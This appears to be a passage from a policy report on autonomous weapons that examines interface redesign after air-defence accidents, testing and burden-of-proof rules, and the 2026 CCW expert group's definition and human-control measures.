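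She also warns that an operator with little real influence may still take the blame for what the system does, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A repair that adds a veto button but leaves no time to use it could put the operator in that position, because investigators would see that the operator had a veto and didn't use it. The redesigned console should at least record what it showed and when, so that investigators can tell whether the operator had a real chance to intervene.

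### Which errors a redesign can reach

FAS's *weapons autonomy* reported at the time that the 2012 directive listed many possible causes of unintended attacks, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, bad communications, faulty code and cyberattack. A new interface would affect some of these causes much more than others.

Redesign can help most with misread displays and confusion over modes. Engineers can put an aircraft's altitude next to its symbol, or make the console show in large letters that a battery will fire as soon as its launchers are ready. Either change costs little compared with a warship or a missile battery.

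Designers need to diagnose a failure correctly before they repair the interface. Puscas attributes the shooting down of Iran Air 655 partly to a confusing display and partly to excessive trust in Aegis. Excessive trust would call for an interface that encourages doubt. But Aegis had the correct flight data, so designers would have done better to make that data harder to miss.

A display can show how closely an object fits the label "missile" and how often the software has confused aircraft with missiles in tests, but it can't correct a misclassification. Narrower criteria for the label would help more, but they are part of the software behind the interface. Criteria that exclude more aircraft may also exclude a few real missiles.

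An alert can show a crew that its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft has failed, which the sailors on the USS Gettysburg didn't know. The alert doesn't identify the aircraft, so the crew also needs another source of information or an instruction to hold fire. Jamming causes a similar problem for drones. The operator's screen can show that the link is lost, but whether the drone then attacks or turns away depends on its programming.

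**Deception.** If a decoy fools the radar, even a clear interface will show a false target. Comparing the radar with a different kind of sensor may expose the decoy. A hacker who gets into the system may also be able to alter the display, which would leave a crew that trusts it worse off than one that doesn't.

A simulator built into the console could let crews practise rare failures, but they would still need time to train on it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. The directive requires an interface that *trained* operators can understand, so even an interface that meets this requirement depends on training.

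A clearer display can't lengthen a missile's flight, but it can reduce the time a crew needs to read the data. Suppose a crew has ten seconds and needs six to find an aircraft's height, speed and identity on separate panels. If one display shows all three and the crew can read it in two seconds, the time left to think doubles from four seconds to eight. When the whole engagement lasts three seconds, a better display can't save enough time to matter. To gain more time, the armed force has to detect the missile earlier, for instance with another ship's radar, or make its decisions before the missile appears.

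If the rules of engagement let a crew fire on one doubtful reading, the crew may do so however good the screen is. Better software with access to records that the targeting database lacked might have flagged the building in Minab as a school, but somebody would still have had to act on the warning.

Designers can't write an alert for an event they haven't imagined. They can try to make the system flag unfamiliar inputs, and Puscas describes proposals for software that reports "I do not know" to its operator. This would be valuable, but it depends on the software detecting unfamiliar inputs, which it may do least reliably in the strangest situations.

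Repairing the interface has a good chance of preventing errors that occur because correct information doesn't reach the operator in time. It can do little when the information is false or missing, or when no human could act on it quickly enough. Many accidents involve both kinds of error, which strengthens the case for repair because removing one cause may prevent the accident.

### Suspending a weapon until it passes a test

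An armed force or a treaty could suspend a weapon or restrict its use while its interface is repaired, rather than leave it in service unchanged or ban it permanently. The suspension or restriction would last until the crew and the machine together pass a test set in advance.

Restricting a weapon's use will often make prohibition unnecessary. As Just Security pointed out about drones that could act alone, autonomy depends partly on what an armed force permits. Commanders can therefore turn off one function and keep the rest of the weapon. They might allow automatic fire only in airspace closed to civilian traffic, or only against objects on a ballistic path.

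The two Patriot accidents show how much the choice of restriction matters. If the batteries had been allowed in 2003 to fire only at ballistic missiles until their classification software passed a test, the British Tornado would probably have survived, because the software had labelled it an anti-radiation missile. But the batteries could not have defended themselves against a real anti-radiation missile. The American F/A-18 would probably still have been lost, because the soldiers who shot it down thought it was an incoming ballistic missile.

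Restrictions can also cause errors. In Hawley's account, the F/A-18 was shot down because of one. The launchers were on standby but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and an officer started a launch without meaning to. Crews need to practise with a restriction before they rely on it in combat.

Setting the test is hard because wrongful attacks are rare. In the 2003 war, Patriot units hit two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one in 20,000. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need about 3/*p* trials without an error, or about 60,000 simulated flights for a rate of one in 20,000. If one wrongful launch occurs, they need about 95,000 in total. Many of the real flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the rate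 per encounter was higher and a somewhat shorter test might be enough.

A computer can run 60,000 simulations quickly, but the test has to include people. At one minute per flight, 60,000 flights would take 1,000 hours, or a working week for 25 crews. A major weapons program can afford that. But crews who know they are being tested will be unusually alert, while real crews may have watched an empty screen for weeks.

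Testers could learn more about supervision by planting 200 wrong classifications among many right ones during ordinary exercises, without warning the crew. If the crew caught 180, its true catch rate would probably be between 85 and 94 per cent. This would show whether the human check is useful, though not how often the software makes mistakes in war. Testers could repeat the exercise with the old and new displays.

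A suspension should also have a deadline. Without one, an armed force can call a weapon "restricted" for ten years while making exceptions whenever it needs them, or opponents can keep raising the standard until the suspension amounts to a ban. If the weapon hasn't met the standard by the deadline, the people who want to keep it should have to make a new case for it.

### The burden of proof

Evidence about how weapons fail is usually incomplete or secret, so the choice between repair and prohibition often depends on who has to supply it. If critics must prove that a weapon is unsafe, it will probably stay in service, because the armed force has the test results. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, answered a question about reviews under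 the directive by saying "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems".

Cummings would require manufacturers, and the armed forces that buy from them, to certify that a weapon is safe and well protected against hacking, under international standards that don't yet exist. She also wants the United States to stop shielding manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents involving autonomous weapons. A company that might have to pay damages for a bad interface would have more reason to find the interface's faults early.

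This rule is fair for a new weapon that searches for targets. The armed force chose to develop it, knows the most about it, and can usually fight without it for another year. The same rule could be dangerous if it applied to every weapon already in service. A navy would have to turn off a gun that has worked for decades until it finished the paperwork proving the gun was safe, and the crew might die in the meantime.

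The burden of proof could instead depend on the function. In 2003, there was good evidence for Patriot as a defence against ballistic missiles, but its operational tests had already revealed a problem with aircraft. Once tests or accidents show a specific danger, the armed force should have to prove that it has fixed that danger before using the function normally. Until then, it could keep using functions that nobody has good reason to doubt.

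Formally, the American system already puts the burden on the armed forces, since a weapon needs approval before it enters service. But the Pentagon itself grants that approval, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon's record on related promises is uneven. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition.

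Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. This finding concerns broader AI guidelines, so it doesn't show that any weapon broke the directive's interface rules. But given the unfilled posts, it would be unwise to keep a weapon in unrestricted use merely because the Pentagon has promised to repair it.

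An outside check would make such promises easier to trust. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Members of Congress could then ask why a weapon had gone back into service. Foreign governments, whose civilians and pilots the weapon may endanger, would still have to rely on the Pentagon's assurances.

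## How a rule on human control could treat some weapons differently

An international rule could give foreign governments firmer assurances than the Pentagon's. Its drafters would have to decide which weapons to cover and which of those to treat more leniently, using a test that lawyers could apply to weapons nobody has built yet. Existing treaties, military directives and proposals contain five kinds of test, based on what a weapon can do, what it is for, what it attacks, how it affects civilians, or whether it is on an agreed list.

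### What a weapon can do

The expert group in Geneva chose this test in September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The description covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a deadly way without intervention by its operator.

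Governments can't easily evade a test based on a weapon's capability by redescribing the weapon. They can't exempt it by promising never to use a function, or by reserving the word "autonomous" for machines more advanced than their own, as Britain did in 2017. But compliance is hard to verify because the capability usually lies in software, and an update can quickly add it to an old drone without changing anything an inspector could see.

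The test also treats careful and careless owners alike. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that in one mode the bomb's software learns what a type of target looks like before the strike, then compares that with its camera images. Users set a policy on whether it may attack secondary targets. Because the bomb can select targets, the rule would cover an air force that picks every target itself and keeps the other functions switched off, as well as one that sends the bomb out to search. Yet the first air force has about as much control as the user of an ordinary guided bomb.

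This test therefore covers a great many weapons, including the ship's gun, and drafters who use it have to write any leniency into the rules themselves.

### What a weapon is for

The CCW already has a rule that depends partly on a weapon's purpose. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't cover incidental blinding from a legitimate military use of lasers, such as disabling an enemy's optical sights. Armed forces still use lasers against equipment, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020).

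The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts some autonomous weapons from its senior review based on their purpose. The current version, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with a commentary, exempts supervised weapons that attack equipment in "local defense" of bases, vehicles or ships with people in them. The exemption covers only defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, which come too fast or in too great numbers for people to handle each threat. The 2012 version had a similar exemption and expressly ruled out selecting people as targets.

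Because these weapons skip only the review, this is a much smaller concession than leaving the ship's gun out of a treaty.

The exemption is easiest to justify when a delay in firing would get people killed. In 2023 the Pentagon extended it to supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An uncrewed ship may be expensive and worth defending, but no crew will die if it sinks. Because almost every weapon defends something, exemptions based on purpose tend to grow in this way.

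Suppose an army protects a base with loitering munitions that fly 30 kilometres out and destroy rocket launchers before they can fire. The army will call this defence, and the soldiers on the base may well be safer, but the munitions search a wide area for targets on the ground, much as the Harpy does. The directive's exemption probably doesn't cover them, since it is for weapons that intercept attacks close to what they protect. A treaty that simply excluded "defensive systems" would not have this limit.

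A narrow purpose doesn't prevent mistakes. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was supervised by a crew, who fired in self-defence, believing the aircraft was a missile. Exempting a weapon because of what its owners intend it to hit does little to address what it might hit by accident.

### What a weapon attacks

A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that makes a weapon fire, such as the heat of an engine. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) suggests using this idea to define the weapons and to decide where the rules should apply. A treaty could then ban profiles that represent people and restrict profiles that represent objects.

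Human Rights Watch's 2020 proposal works in much the same way. It covers every weapon that selects and attacks targets by processing sensor data. It would ban weapons that use such data to select people and weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and would impose duties on the users of all others. In 2013 the organisation expected a ban to exclude missile defences because they were not fully autonomous. The treaty it proposed in 2020 would cover them but probably not ban them.

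The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed wording that would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person triggers by "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase comes from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The proposed wording would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

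The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, which under human rights law may use force only when absolutely necessary, and to armed groups and criminals. A government that rejects the argument about dignity could still accept the prohibition for these reasons.

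The second proposal deals with objects whose status changes. Unlike a tank, which remains a military object wherever it goes, a civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stops being one when it returns to civilian use, which may happen before the weapon arrives.

A ship's gun that fires only at missiles would satisfy both proposals. So would a Harpy that attacks only military radars, even though it searches a large area for hours and nobody can call it back. The ICRC would separately limit how long weapons like the Harpy can operate, how large an area they can cover and the situations in which armed forces may use them.

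A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back is harder to classify. Arguably, it is a military objective because of its use, not its nature. If so, an army fighting a militia that relied on such trucks could not lawfully use autonomous weapons against them, but the militia could use the same weapons against the army's tanks.

The type of target also doesn't indicate how good the sensor is. Sari points out that even if a lawyer establishes that mobile rocket launchers are military by nature, the object the sensor has found may be an ice-cream van.

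This is part of a wider disagreement between Sari and the ICRC. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and that this person must be satisfied then that every strike it might make will be lawful. Limiting the types of target makes that judgement more realistic. Sari replies that the law requires attackers to verify the particular object they are attacking, which the weapon hasn't yet found when it is activated. If only a person could make the legal assessments, and only before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't accept.

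Sari would let software do some of the verification if its users can anticipate how it will perform. Alternatively, programmers could make the weapon break off any attack that raises a question it can't handle, such as whether the expected harm to nearby civilians is excessive.

His objection is strong for a Harpy, because the radar it eventually finds may be beside a hospital. It matters less for a gun that defends one ship, because an officer who knows there are no civilians in the surrounding sea and sky can judge in advance nearly everything that could matter about the next shot.

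### How a weapon affects civilians

In 2008 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosive charges. The charges hit whatever is in a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people for years. According to Human Rights Watch's 2020 paper, the declaration that launched the negotiations committed governments to prohibiting cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". The negotiators then had to decide which weapons with several charges were acceptable.

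Article 2(2)(c) leaves out a munition that has five features, which the negotiators chose to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the danger from unexploded charges:

- The munition contains fewer than ten explosive charges.
- Each charge weighs more than four kilograms.
- The design of each charge enables it to detect and attack a single object.
- Each charge has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it doesn't go off.
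- Each charge also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Two European artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish Bonus, fit this description. Each releases two charges that search for armoured vehicles. The American CBU-105 bomb has 40 charges and doesn't fit.

This article is the closest precedent for excluding a weapon because it spares civilians. Its great practical advantage is that nobody has to measure how many civilians a weapon has saved. An inspector can count and weigh the charges, and a manufacturer knows what to build.

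However, the third feature is awkward for campaigners against autonomous weapons, because it requires each charge to find its own target. Governments wrote the treaty to protect civilians, yet it restricts a shell less partly because a sensor selects what the shell hits. The negotiators were comparing it with shells that scatter their charges blindly, and the sensor is an improvement on those.

Article 36 worried about how well these weapons' sensors distinguish a tank from a tractor, but none of the five features concerns this. Engineers can largely prevent scattered and unexploded charges through better design, but the danger of hitting a wrong target depends much more on what else is in the area.

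A similar checklist for missile defences could require rounds that destroy themselves when they miss, and a gun fixed to the thing it defends. A requirement that keeps airliners safe would be harder to write. Many anti-ship missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner, so a speed threshold wouldn't tell them apart. A height threshold would help over the open sea, but much less near an airport.

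Article 2(2)(c) is also a scope exclusion. If drafters copied it for missile defences, navies would be exempt from the new rules on training and displays. Judging by the air-defence accidents, those rules seem to be among the most useful.

### Whether a weapon is on an agreed list

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. A protocol listed the existing types by name, so the parties did not have to argue about whether a Soviet T-72 was a tank. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise name the Phalanx gun and the Iron Dome interceptor as weapons that armed forces may use in automatic mode.

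A list of named weapons would make clear which ones get lenient treatment, but a weapon can change while its name stays the same. The US Navy bought the Phalanx to destroy missiles, and a later version can also fire at small boats with people in them. If the entry were only "Phalanx", the new function would be treated as leniently as the old one. The entry would have to specify the version, the permitted targets and perhaps where the weapon may be used.

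A list also favours countries that already own the weapons on it. A country that develops a safer interceptor must wait for other countries to add it to the list, and a rival could block the addition indefinitely in a forum that decides by consensus.

### Strict control unless governments agree otherwise

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini combine several of these tests. They first set out three roles for human control. It must be a fail-safe that prevents breaches of IHL, ensure that someone is accountable, and ensure that a person, who can act morally, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

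They reject a single level of control for all weapons. They think the Dutch "wider loop" approach, in which people exercise control while planning an operation, is too permissive for a weapon that attacks targets it comes across later. But one strict procedure for every weapon would unnecessarily restrict defences against rockets and missiles.

Their solution is to require the two highest of Sharkey's five levels by default. A person would have to choose each target, either unaided or from options that a program suggests. Governments could permit lower levels only by international agreement, in the form of "if-then" rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest how such rules might work:

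- A person need only approve the program's choice when planners already know that the target exists and have mapped it with reasonable certainty. The same level could be enough for targets that appear during a mission in a structured setting, once a person confirms that no civilians are there.
- A person need only supervise, with the power to override the program, when the weapon defends a site or vehicle with people in it. The examples are the Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German Mantis.
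- If a weapon loiters, learns how to make decisions or works in a swarm, it needs a higher level of control because it is less predictable.
- No agreement could allow a weapon to select and attack targets without human involvement after activation.

Unlike Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini can treat the ship's gun differently from the Harpy, because the gun is supervised and defends a crewed ship, while the Harpy loiters unsupervised.

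The model's "exceptions" are lower levels of human control, not exemptions from it. A lower level is acceptable only if it still fulfils all three roles. The model is therefore an accommodating definition, but stricter than Horowitz and Scharre's. Decades of use without controversy would not qualify a weapon for a lower level, and governments that wanted to keep the weapon would have to persuade other governments.

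The excepted weapons would also remain subject to the rest of the treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini's outline includes duties on training and design, so that operators get information they can understand and an explanation of the machine's recommendations. It also includes measures for transparency and verification.

The Patriot accidents suggest that human supervision with a veto may not always fulfil the first role. An exception for all weapons that defend crewed sites would cover Patriot when it fires automatically at aircraft. Governments could avoid this by limiting the exception to defence against incoming munitions, in places where the crew knows about any civilian air traffic.

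The strict default is also a political problem, because no navy would accept a treaty that made its guns unlawful until every other government agreed to an exception. So negotiators would have to settle the main exceptions before anyone signed. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the prospect of such exceptions could make governments less unhappy with a requirement for human control.

### The definition that governments adopted in 2026

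Governments faced the same choice in the drafts leading to September's text. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Its draft left open whether to exclude certain types of system later. Such an exclusion would have been the natural way for governments to leave out missile defences.

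Some delegations wanted a definition based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On 4 September 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that the group had considered these proposals but not adopted them. According to the UN's speech-recognition transcript, the chair also said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including how the weapon attacks. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

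Paragraph 25 of that report says the weapon must be capable of attacking "in a way that results in loss of life", a phrase that the December draft did not have. Under the chair's reading, this still covers a gun that a navy uses only against missiles, because the gun is capable of killing the pilot of an aircraft.

Lundgren and Wood note that even a system designed to attack only objects can kill people when debris from a target falls on an inhabited area. On their reading, the definition could cover even an interceptor that cannot attack a crewed aircraft, and they call the definition far too broad.

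One could reply that the phrase refers to the attack on the target, not to debris that falls afterwards. The text would support this reply better if it excluded debris, as the laser protocol excludes incidental blinding. As the text stands, Lundgren and Wood's reading fits the chair's emphasis on capability. Their reading makes a practical difference mainly for small interceptors, because the larger air defences can kill people directly.

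Lundgren and Wood argue that the basic definition of an autonomous weapon should cover defensive and offensive weapons, and weapons that attack people or objects, so that it doesn't prejudge the debate about any of them. They would leave a weapon's use out of that definition. Drafters can then add narrower categories for particular rules. Under this approach, the ship's gun would count as an autonomous weapon, and a separate category for missile defences could carry lighter duties.

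The final definition leaves out some weapons. The chair explained that a person may choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, and contrasted this with choosing only a category and letting the weapon find targets within it. A CBU-105 that a pilot releases over an identified column of tanks therefore seems to fall outside the definition, while a Harpy looking for any radar of a certain type falls inside it. This settles much of the old argument over what "selecting" a target means, although it may be hard to tell where a formation ends when other vehicles are moving through it.

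Sari finds another source of breadth in a change of wording. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they are "operating together". Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Because the battery can fire without the data, the station would not have been part of the weapon under the old wording. Under the new wording it might be, and governments might then have to review its legality as they review weapons. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. If Sari is right, a targeting platform such as Maven could count as part of an autonomous weapon whenever it sends data to one.

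### What the text requires of operators

Switzerland's delegate described the text as two-tier, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. The text prohibits some weapons and uses and regulates the rest. The December draft prohibited weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and uses whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. A well-run missile defence would be in the regulated tier.

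For that tier, the December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed and gave five measures. The weapon should operate under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations. Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or deactivate itself. Armed forces should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

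The ship's gun can satisfy all five, because none of them requires a person to approve each shot. The draft therefore accommodated missile defences by describing control in a way they could satisfy, without excluding or exempting them.

A Harpy could also satisfy most of the measures. Its users can set an area and a time limit, and the draft gives no maximum for either. Operators cannot recall the version Scharre and Horowitz described after launch, but a self-destruct mechanism would satisfy the fourth measure.

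By July 2026, the text no longer included the fifth measure, which restricted targets to military objectives. The ICRC wrote that this loss, together with the lack of any ban on targeting people, significantly undermined the text. The loss makes little difference for a gun that stays on its ship and fires at missiles, but it matters much more for a weapon that moves through a town.

On 3 September the chair deleted another paragraph, under which states were not to make, acquire or transfer weapons they could not use lawfully. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

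The group also changed the central phrase to "control and human judgment". In 2025 the United States had objected to combining judgement and control "in a single package" because states understood the terms differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Human Rights Watch had urged the group on 1 September 2026 to attach the word "human" to both terms. Greece's delegate preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to the United Nations transcript. Without that clarification, a government could have argued, as Tim McFarland did in 2018, that well-written software is itself a form of control.

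Before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate gave several interpretations of the text. One was that paragraph 36(d) doesn't prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within limits that a person authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Another was that the text doesn't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The chair agreed to include the statement in the record, but it remains one government's interpretation.

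Turkey's reading is reasonable and probably necessary for a ship that shoots down missiles. But "self-protection" also covers an uncrewed armoured vehicle that fires at people running towards it, who may be soldiers or frightened civilians. The group refused to let a weapon's purpose decide whether the definition covers it. Under Turkey's reading, purpose would still affect how much control governments decide a weapon needs.

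The December draft's measures on supervision were brief. States "should provide" understandable human-machine interfaces, instructions, and training in what the weapon can and can't do. They should also prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". An armed force could claim to have met the second measure by giving its crews a lecture on automation bias, since the draft includes no test of whether crews still catch the machine's errors.

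Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's paragraph on interfaces and training in March 2026. But the campaign wanted a binding treaty, and in *Box IV* (2026) it objected to another part of the draft, which included automation bias, because it presented its measures as additional to states' legal obligations.

The later texts weaken one requirement. The December text required states to ensure, through testing and training, that the relevant people understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. On 3 September the chair said such understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft required only that these things *can* be understood. The chair's summary of the final report, in the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting later that month, uses the same wording.

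The difference matters in cases like that of the Patriot crews in 2003, who could have understood the software's limits but had not received the test results. An armed force with crews in that position would have breached the December wording but might satisfy the later one.

The text became stronger in another respect. The July draft required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and also called for traceability and explainability. The December draft had nothing so specific. Some delegations complained that these were not agreed legal terms, but the chair kept them in the revised draft of 3 September and added explanations. That draft also kept the safeguards against bias, which Armenia's delegate welcomed. The predictability requirement, if governments take it seriously, could do more than any of the interface measures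 to restrict a weapon that searches a town.

### The mandate until 2028

The GGE recommended that the treaty's members endorse its text at their review conference in November 2026 and decide by consensus how to continue. Austria wanted the members to start negotiating a protocol, and argued in September that another mandate only to hold discussions would not resolve the outstanding issues.

Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The members instead have until 2028 to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional (NPR, 2026).

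The negotiators can still reconsider exclusions, because under paragraph 25(c) the definition does not prejudge future understandings. But they decide by consensus, so a government with automatic missile defences can block a rule requiring its crews to approve every shot, and a government that distrusts those defences can block an exclusion for them. The present wording on control avoids that confrontation by letting crews keep using these defences without giving the weapons any special status.
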